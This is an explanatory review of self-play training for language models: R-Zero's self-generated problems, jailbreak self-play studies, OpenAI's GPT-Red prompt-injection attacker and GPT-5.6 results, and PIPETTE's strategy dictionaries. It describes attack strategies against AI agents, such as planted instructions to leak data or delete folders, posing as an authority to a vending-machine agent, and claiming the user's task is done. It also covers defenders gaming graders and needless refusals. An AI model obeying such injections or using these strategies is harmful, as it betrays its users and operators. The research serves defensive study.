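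distance from the best Solver ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β is a training setting that controls how freely the model explores. The right-hand side is largest at p = ½, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, compared with 0.09 at p = 0.9. Because this is only a lower bound, it guarantees some room for improvement on evenly split problems but doesn't prove that the model learns the most from them.

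The argument also treats p as the Solver's success rate, but p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, and the Solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The label is 12, so p is 0.5 and the Challenger earns the full reward. The Solver then trains on the problem and learns to give the wrong answer more often.

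### What the Solver gained

Huang, Yu and colleagues tried R-Zero on four models and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems, from school to competition level. The table gives average scores after three rounds. "Untrained Challenger" means the Solver trained on problems from a Challenger that had received no rewards. *Absolute Zero* (2025) is a rival method in which one model sets and solves its own coding tasks.

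| Model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | *Absolute Zero* | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

Training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the gain for Qwen3 4B and both OctoThinker models, but only a third for Qwen3 8B, which improved mostly from problems that had not been tuned to its weaknesses.

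The Solvers also improved on three general reasoning tests, where Qwen3 4B's average rose from 26.3 to 31.2. The paper's abstract reports that this model gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning, but the detailed results imply gains of 7.36 and 4.81.

Removing the repetition penalty lowered Qwen3 4B's mathematics score by 3.3 points. Removing the filter in step four lowered the mathematics score by 1.7 points and the general score by 4.5. The filter selects problems of suitable difficulty and discards those on which the Solver's answers vary widely, since such problems are often badly posed.

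### An answer key that gets worse

The filter did not keep the labels accurate. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked samples of the labels for Qwen3 4B against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, against answers from Google's Gemini. The last column gives the Solver's mathematics score from another set of evaluations, where the third-round score is slightly lower than in the main results.

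| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o (%) | Labels correct, by Gemini (%) | Solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2 | 46.5 |

Neither reference model grades perfectly, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is large in both columns. The problems were also getting harder. According to GPT-4o's grading, the Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. As the problems approached the limit of the Solver's ability, its most common answer was wrong more often.

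Bad labels do not fully explain why the scores eventually fell. By Gemini's count, more than half the labels in the third round were wrong, yet the 4B model scored highest in that round. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its answers less varied and strengthens its existing biases.

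Using two separate copies of the model helped. When one copy was used for both roles, 63.4% of its labels were correct in the first round and 32.6% in the third, and its score declined after the first round. The researchers think a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Checking answers without people

R-Zero treats a problem as useful for training when the Solver's answers split evenly, but an even split also means that only half the answers support the label. Choosing the most instructive problems therefore tends to select the least reliable labels. Validators for *Beat the AI* also had more trouble with questions aimed at stronger models, but R-Zero has the further problem that it trains the Solver on its own wrong answers, which teaches it to repeat them.

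In Amazon's contest, a scanner and independent experts decided which side had won, so a defender's mistaken belief that its code was safe did not become the label. The scanner and the experts could still be wrong, and an attacker could exploit the scanner's false alarms. This approach required a pool of 30 experts and three verdicts per conversation, which is partly why Amazon limited the number of conversations. R-Zero needs only computation, including 80,000 answers per round to label the Challenger's 8,000 problems.

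A program can sometimes provide an independent check without experts. *LongZero* (2026) notes that *Absolute Zero* verifies its tasks by running code. R-Zero has unreliable labels, but it still scored higher than *Absolute Zero* in mathematics on all four models. However, R-Zero practised on mathematics and *Absolute Zero* on code, so the comparison doesn't show that checking is unimportant. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same design to models that search for information, and rewards questions that are difficult and verifiable.

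Tasks such as creative writing or conversation have no clear right answer for a program to check or for repeated answers to agree on. Huang, Yu and colleagues call this R-Zero's main limitation. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model, a judge, and trains it alongside the other two using predefined pairs of better and worse replies. A trained judge can make systematic mistakes too, so a developer would still need some outside check on its verdicts.

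A developer can combine self-made problems with labelled ones, whose answers people have already checked. Huang, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the Solver from each round on an existing set of labelled mathematics problems. At its best, Qwen3 4B scored 2.35 points higher than a copy trained on the labelled problems alone, and Qwen3 8B scored 3.69 points higher. Training on the self-made problems first and the labelled ones afterwards worked better than mixing them.

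## OpenAI's GPT-Red and prompt injection

R-Zero had no outside check on its answers, so its answer key became less accurate during training. A program can often check whether an attack on an AI agent worked. OpenAI used such checks to train GPT-Red, a model that searches for prompt injections, and then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks GPT-Red found. This is dynamic adversarial collection with a trained model in place of the crowd workers. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

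### Why agents cannot simply refuse

An agent that handles someone's email has to read whatever strangers send. It may also read web pages, shared files and code that other people wrote. The model receives all of this as text, just as it receives its user's instructions, so anyone who can write some of it can plant an instruction, such as one to upload private data or run a program.

Developers train models to give some sources more authority than others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes an "instruction hierarchy" in which the system's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools such as web search comes last. A direct prompt injection is a user's attempt to override the system's or developer's instructions. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, through material the agent reads.

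A chat model can refuse a harmful request because the person asking wants something they shouldn't have. In an indirect injection, a stranger wrote the attack, and the user may only have asked for a summary of the morning's email. The agent should ignore the planted instruction and finish the summary. If it stopped at the first suspicious sentence, a single email could stop it from working. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, makes the related point that a model that does less is harder to attack, but that this "is not useful robustness".

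People can find these weaknesses, though it takes many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Testing a defence against a collection of past attacks is not enough to show that it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

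### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In self-play, the attacker changes along with the defender, so the defender never trains against a fixed set of attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tried this on jailbreaks. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025 and uses one model for both roles:

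1. The attacker receives a request from WildJailbreak. Half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. It rewrites the request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The same model replies as the defender. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.
4. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
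5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles.

The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the reverse of the defender's, so it can gain points by provoking a needless refusal as well as by getting harmful help. The attacker also gets a separate reward for keeping the original request's intent.

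Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero and a harmful reply scores less. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If any prompt gave the defender a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. However, the proof doesn't show that training ever reaches this point, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the reply as safe. The real scoring rules also differ from the proof's assumption because they penalise refusing a harmless request.

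The table shows the effect on four models, in percent. The first two result columns give the share of harmful prompts the model answered. The "human jailbreaks" come from a collection called DAN. The last column gives the model's win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation.

| Model | Disguised harmful | Human jailbreaks | Disguised harmless, answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 51.7 → 33.0 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
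| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.7 → 10.6 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 54.0 → 23.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |

The paper's abstract reports safety improvements of "up to 95%". That figure matches Llama's result on a set of undisguised harmful requests, where the share it answered fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Averaged across the safety tests, each of these four models improved by between 33% and 45%. Llama also lost some conversational quality, but the Qwen models did not.

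To measure the effect of the changing attacker, Liu and colleagues trained the 14B Qwen model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. It answered 50.5% of the disguised harmful prompts, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On the human jailbreaks, the two versions were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The advantage of self-play was clearest on prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. Against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that adapts over several turns, self-play lowered the success rate only from 76% to 66%.

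By one measure of semantic diversity, self-play made the attacks 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o classified the attacks by tactic and found that the attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

In the same comparison, the latent perturbations from the earlier experiments made Llama very safe but cut its compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, compliance was about 95%.

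In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate models for the attacker and the defender. They first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between the two, freezing one model while the other trained for ten steps. Each of the defender's batches mixed attacks with harmless requests. The defender was always Qwen 2.5 7B. The figures are again percentages.

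| Attacker used in training | Disguised harmful, answered | Human jailbreaks, answered | XSTest harmless, answered | Disguised harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender, but that defender refused about a tenth of the disguised harmless requests. Its compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell by only two points.

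Starting with a strong attacker also helped. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's separate training, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without that training, the defender answered an average of 32.1% of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 21.8% with the full method, though results varied widely between runs. Removing a model's refusals did not make it as effective an attacker as this training did. One Llama model without refusals succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14% of goals, while a trained 7B attacker succeeded on 72.5%.

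However, the Microsoft attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem, mainly because they affect the choice of individual tokens rather than the strategy. The researchers suspect that this mode collapse is why the defender remained weak against human jailbreaks. One of their suggestions for future work is to train the attacker against a varied pool of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

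### GPT-Red's training loop

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the system in detail. Eric Wallace also led the 20-round inference study, in which workers facing a retrained model wrote steadily more complex sentences. GPT-Red's training repeats a similar cycle automatically:

1. **Choose a task and a defender.** The tasks come from the ones OpenAI already uses to train agents, such as researching a question online, reading email or fixing code.
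2. **Choose where untrusted text may appear.** This could be the body of an email or a section of a web page. The attacker also receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data or delete a folder.
3. **Let the attacker test and revise.** GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and edits it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
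4. **Reject invalid attacks.** An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
5. **Run the defender.** The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender carry on with its task from that point.
6. **Score both sides.** GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack wanted. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. **Update both models** by reinforcement learning.

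The sixth step deals with refusal, since a defender that doesn't complete the task cannot earn full marks. It also means validation takes less work than in earlier human projects, because many of the goals leave a trace that a program can check for, and the original task already has a way to score success.

In an experiment with an attacker that had no special training, attacks tested and revised over a series of queries succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red can also write programs that generate many variations of an attack and test them together.

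To test whether the attacker needs to keep learning, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model on tasks from *IH-Challenge*. They compared three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. Guo and colleagues had already used these tasks, with new attacks generated during training, to raise GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

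The full version of GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models and against defenders that were also being trained. Wallace and colleagues describe its training as the largest documented safety training run. They do not give its cost, but few organisations outside the largest AI companies could afford a run of this size.

### What counts as a valid attack

Human validators had to discard questions that fooled a model only because the questions were bad. GPT-Red could produce a similarly invalid success by changing something a real attacker couldn't change. For example, an attacker might control a paragraph on a web page but not the search tool the agent used to find it.

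The rules therefore limit GPT-Red to a single tool result or a small set of unimportant files. It cannot edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. Some environments also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's normal output format. When GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the defender needs for its task. In the jailbreak environments, an attack cannot already contain the forbidden information and just ask for a translation, because the reply would tell the user nothing new. Programs and language models check these conditions.

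The checks don't catch everything. In the direct-injection experiments, attackers often found ambiguous instructions, where a reasonable reply still broke the rule as the grading program applied it. This resembles the older problem of vague questions. A defender trained on many such cases could get better at satisfying the grader without becoming safer.

GPT-Red also has advantages that most real attackers lack. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is about to alter. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probability the defender gave each token. These advantages help it find training examples quickly, but they make its success rate a poor estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

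### Why several defenders help

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Once an attack works, reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for repeating it, which leaves little incentive to try others until the defender improves.

Suppose there are nine defenders and three strategies, and each strategy works on a different set of three defenders. An attacker that always uses the first strategy succeeds a third of the time, while one that tests each defender and picks the right strategy succeeds every time. Training against the whole group therefore rewards the attacker for finding each defender's weakness.

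Wallace and colleagues tried this with nine fixed defenders. When they tested the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight, many did not transfer. This shows that the attacker had adapted to individual models, but not how many distinct strategies it had, which is harder to measure.

Letting the defenders learn also helped keep the attacker from getting stuck. During self-play, the attacker's success rate against a defender repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker made simple attempts to override instructions early on and more elaborate ones later, including text that imitates the defender's written reasoning. Later versions of the attacker also outperformed earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so they had not forgotten how to beat old defenders. An attacker trained against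 a fixed model did well mainly against that model.

### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI recreated the contest from Dziemian and colleagues' study, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

Part of this lead comes from being able to test attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so its training also contributed to the lead.

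Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. The contest could not measure that ability because it fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. Someone testing a new product for weaknesses would first have to work out who might attack it, through which channel and for what purpose, whereas GPT-Red receives this information at the start.

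Two smaller tests were closer to real use. The first targeted an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as someone with authority over it. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelling another customer's order.

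In the second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten new scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers cannot use its skills.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, to make the test harder than the training. They also left one dataset from each area, such as web search, out of the training, and left out agentic coding entirely.

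The results vary a great deal between tests. The table expresses all of them as attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% |
| New attacks in the contest's scenarios | GPT-Red | Below 4% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| The contest's original attacks | People | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

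Wallace and colleagues report defence rates of just over 50% to 89% for the tests in the first row. These are the worst results partly because the tests were selected for difficulty. Some used the stronger half of the attacks, chosen because they had already worked often, and the others covered tasks on which GPT-5.6 had not been trained against attacks. Grading errors also make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

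The contest figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including those unlikely to work. The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but nobody selected the attacks for having beaten another model. The contest tested GPT-5.6 without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

Direct injections are the easier kind to resist, since they resemble the training tasks more closely and each involves a conflict between a user's message and an instruction of higher rank. With an indirect injection, an agent reading a long web page has to notice that one passage is an attack while still using the rest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added results for both kinds to the model's system card in August. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed on 0.05% of direct attacks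 and 3.77% of indirect ones. The smaller Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks, so greater size did not bring greater robustness to them. TechRepublic notes that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in practice.

GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 is not directly comparable to its rate of below 4% against GPT-5.6, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are much easier than others, but a low rate per attempt can still mean a substantial risk from someone who keeps trying.

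Tests that stay the same between models give a fairer picture of the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports results on two sets of known indirect attacks, one targeting connected services such as email and the other using stronger attacks on web search and developer-provided functions. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

| Model | Connected services | Search and functions |
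|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

GPT-5.1 is the best baseline because it had robustness training but no attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI began using the precursors with GPT-5.2, whereas the company's announcement says GPT-5.3. The later models also differ from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without the attacks. The production results show the effect of the whole process, so the controlled experiment on the smaller model is better evidence that self-play itself helps.

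OpenAI reports that ordinary capabilities stayed the same and that it found no sign, in tests for over-refusal, that the gains came from refusing legitimate requests. This is consistent with the scoring, which required defenders to finish their tasks.

### Learning the sparring partner's habits

GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. GPT-5.6 may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, much as Jia and Liang's retrained model learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. If so, a different attacker might fool GPT-5.6 much more easily.

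The results on agentic coding are evidence against the narrowest version of this objection. GPT-5.6 had seen no attacks in that area during training, yet it resisted more than half of the coding attacks. This shows that the defence carries over to new tasks, but GPT-Red wrote those attacks too, so the results don't show whether it carries over to new attackers.

The human attacks are better evidence on that point because GPT-Red had no part in writing them. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from the contest and did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game. However, people wrote these attacks for other models, and a fixed set can only show that old attacks no longer work. In the 2021 question-generation project, people attacked the finished model and could adjust to it. The GPT-Red paper reports no test in which people could do the same with GPT-5.6.

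According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, even though it was much better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI treats that test as a rough guide, but the result suggests that the protection doesn't extend far beyond the kinds of attack GPT-Red trained on.

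The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, improved in both areas. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the defence rate against indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. The rate for direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI also dropped the two older sets of known attacks because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

The same system card comes closer to answering the objection. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that generated no training data, and Astra refused a high proportion of all the prompts. Astra also improved against attackers that adapted over several turns and were, according to OpenAI, quite different from those used in training. These results concern jailbreaks, so they support the general method more than they support the figures for prompt injection. OpenAI also built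 all of these attackers, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model forces the next attacker to improve. Their self-play experiments show that this can happen within a training run. It may become harder to sustain as defenders improve, because an attacker that almost never succeeds receives almost no reward to learn from. At a success rate of 0.21%, GPT-Red would need nearly 500 attempts on average for each success. Continuing to train it against older and weaker models as well would produce more successes, but many would come from attacks that the newest model already resists.

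## PIPETTE and the variety of attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared attackers whose successful prompt injections served as training data. In three of their four comparisons, the attacker that succeeded more often supplied the worse data. They suspect that this attacker kept repeating a few strategies, so they built a system that rewards an attacker for finding new ones. Agents trained with that system were much harder to hijack, but the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks.

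### Two attackers, four comparisons

He and colleagues started with two published methods for training an attacking model by reinforcement learning. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) introduced one, RL-Hammer. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the other, which is designed for strong defences, where almost all of the attacker's early attempts fail.

Each method attacked two small open models on 560 task pairs. A pair combines a job for the agent with something an attacker wants it to do instead, such as sending money to the wrong account. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The counts were much closer on Llama 3.1 8B, where PISmith collected 1,783 successful attacks and RL-Hammer collected 1,671.

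The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to take the same actions during an attack that it had taken without one.

They tested the models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, a separate set of simulated agent tasks, using three attacks that were not in the training data. One attack used fixed text. The other two, TAP and GENETIC, are search programs that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times in response to what the agent does. The table shows the number of pairs on which each model followed the attacker's instructions under whichever of the three attacks did best.

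| Model | Training | With RL-Hammer's attacks | With PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

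Only the gap in the top row, 11 against 19, is large. The others are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Even the large gap is not conclusive, because two equally robust models would differ by that much about one time in ten in independent samples of 40. The Llama rows are also weak evidence about the value of a bigger collection, because PISmith's was only 7% bigger.

RL-Hammer's advantage in the top row may come partly from the agent trained on its attacks doing less overall. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 53 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 after training on PISmith's. The four comparisons therefore don't prove that a more successful attacker supplies worse data, but they give no reason to expect better data from it.

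The percentages are high because He and colleagues picked 40 pairs on which simple attacks had already worked against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, advises reading the numbers as a stress test on known weak spots.

### Mode collapse

He and colleagues suspect mode collapse, which also affected the attackers in the Microsoft self-play study and in OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender. If an attacker finds that it can mislead an agent by claiming the user's task is already finished, it can make the same claim on hundreds of tasks, and each success adds another example to the collection.

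Yin and colleagues describe the collapse as starting when a defence is so strong that nearly every attempt fails. Training then reinforces whatever the few successes have in common, so the next attempts are more alike and less likely to reveal something new. PISmith counters this with a bonus for keeping the attacker's choice of each next token less predictable. The bonus shrinks as the success rate rises, so it is smallest once the attacker has found a strategy that works and gains the most reward from repeating it.

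Rewarding an attacker for varied attacks doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, the attacker earned extra reward when its attacks had dissimilar embeddings (here, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text). A separate language model's similarity rating for the attacks fell from 0.96 to 0.01, and the attacks still succeeded 99% of the time. But when the researchers read them, they found the same strategy with irrelevant text added. When the reward was for using different words, the attacker changed its phrasing and capitalization. Amazon's variety score also compared wording, so it could have missed the same kind of repetition.

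Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, measured how much variety an attacker can lose. Their system trains a jailbreak attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and penalises attacks that resemble earlier successful ones. They tested it without the penalty, without the changing opponents, and without either. In the table, diversity runs from 0 (nearly identical attacks) to 1, and the last two columns give attack success in percent.

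| Attacker's training | Diversity | Nemotron Nano 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opponents and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Changing opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

The attacker with almost no variety had the highest success rate against Nemotron, the weaker model, but hardly ever succeeded against Llama, the stronger one. The paper's text gives its success rate against Llama as 2.8%, apparently from the row above in the table. A developer who saw only the Nemotron column would have chosen the worst of the four attackers for finding weaknesses in Llama. Changing opponents preserved far more variety than the penalty did, which fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red. However, the diversity score is based on wording and embeddings, so a score of 0.588 doesn't show that the attacker had many strategies.

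### OpenAI's 2024 method

OpenAI had tried to separate an attack's method from its subject two years earlier. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work into two parts:

1. A language model produced thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack had achieved it.
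2. Reinforcement learning trained an attacker to achieve these goals. The attacker made a series of attempts at each goal, and from the second attempt on it earned more for differing from its earlier ones.

Varied goals alone were not enough, because the attacker would use the same format for unrelated subjects. The researchers therefore estimated which part of each attack's embedding reflected its goal, removed that part, and compared what was left:

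style reward = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier attempt

An attempt with a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one earns 0.1, before further scaling. The program multiplies this by the reward for success, so an original but ineffective attack scores poorly. It also penalises long attacks, because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to appear different.

The attacks targeted GPT-4 Turbo. Higher style diversity again means the attacks differ more. OpenAI could not run the second method on prompt injection because no single classifier can judge success for every goal.

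| Method | Jailbreaks: success | Jailbreaks: style diversity | Injections: success | Injections: style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.05 | n/a | n/a |
| Varied goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Varied goals, trained on series of attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

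For jailbreaks, the full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. For prompt injection, the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Beutel and colleagues also tested an older method that rewards novelty. Its attacks scored reasonably well on diversity but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The main experiments don't retrain a defender on the attacks, so they can't show whether more varied attacks make better training data. The style reward also compares an attempt only with others in the same series, so an attacker with five good strategies could use the same five for every goal and still earn the reward.

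### A dictionary of strategies

PIPETTE's attacking half, PIPETTE-Red, compares descriptions of how the attacks work and keeps a record of strategies from the whole training run. It works like this:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An injection that combines two strategies gets two descriptions.
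2. Another model converts each description into an embedding.
3. A program looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. The set of 32 is the dictionary.
4. When the attacker produces a new injection, the program finds the dictionary entries that best match its description. A larger language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how fully those entries account for the way the injection works.
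5. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding strategies that the old one explained poorly.

The third step solves this problem:

minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X holds the embeddings of the descriptions, D holds the 32 strategies, and Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the descriptions, and the second penalises using many strategies at once, so a higher α favours combinations of fewer strategies.

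The rating from step four, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score E. The attacker's extra reward is:

coverage reward = s × (1 − E)

Here, s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. Suppose the dictionary already contains the strategy of claiming that the user's task is finished. A working injection that makes this claim in new words gets the top rating, so E is 1 and the coverage reward is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. A working injection whose strategy is missing from the dictionary gets the lowest rating, so E is 0 and the reward is 1. A failed injection gets no reward, however original it is, which keeps the attacker from writing nonsense.

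The attacker still gets its ordinary reward for a repeated success. PIPETTE-Red compares six attempts at a time, standardises each kind of reward within the six, and gives coverage half the weight of success. If four of the six work and one of those four uses an entirely new strategy, that attempt gets a combined score of 1.83. The three repeats get 0.48 each, about a quarter as much, and the two failures get −1.64 each.

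The program builds each new dictionary from a pool that still includes the old entries. Without them, the attacker could return to a strategy that was no longer in the dictionary and earn the reward for it again.

He and colleagues also used dictionaries to look for mode collapse in the two older attackers. For each attacker, they built a dictionary from everything it had found up to a given point in training, then measured how well the dictionary explained injections from the fixed-text attack, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first 50 steps or so and sometimes fell. PIPETTE-Red's score eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

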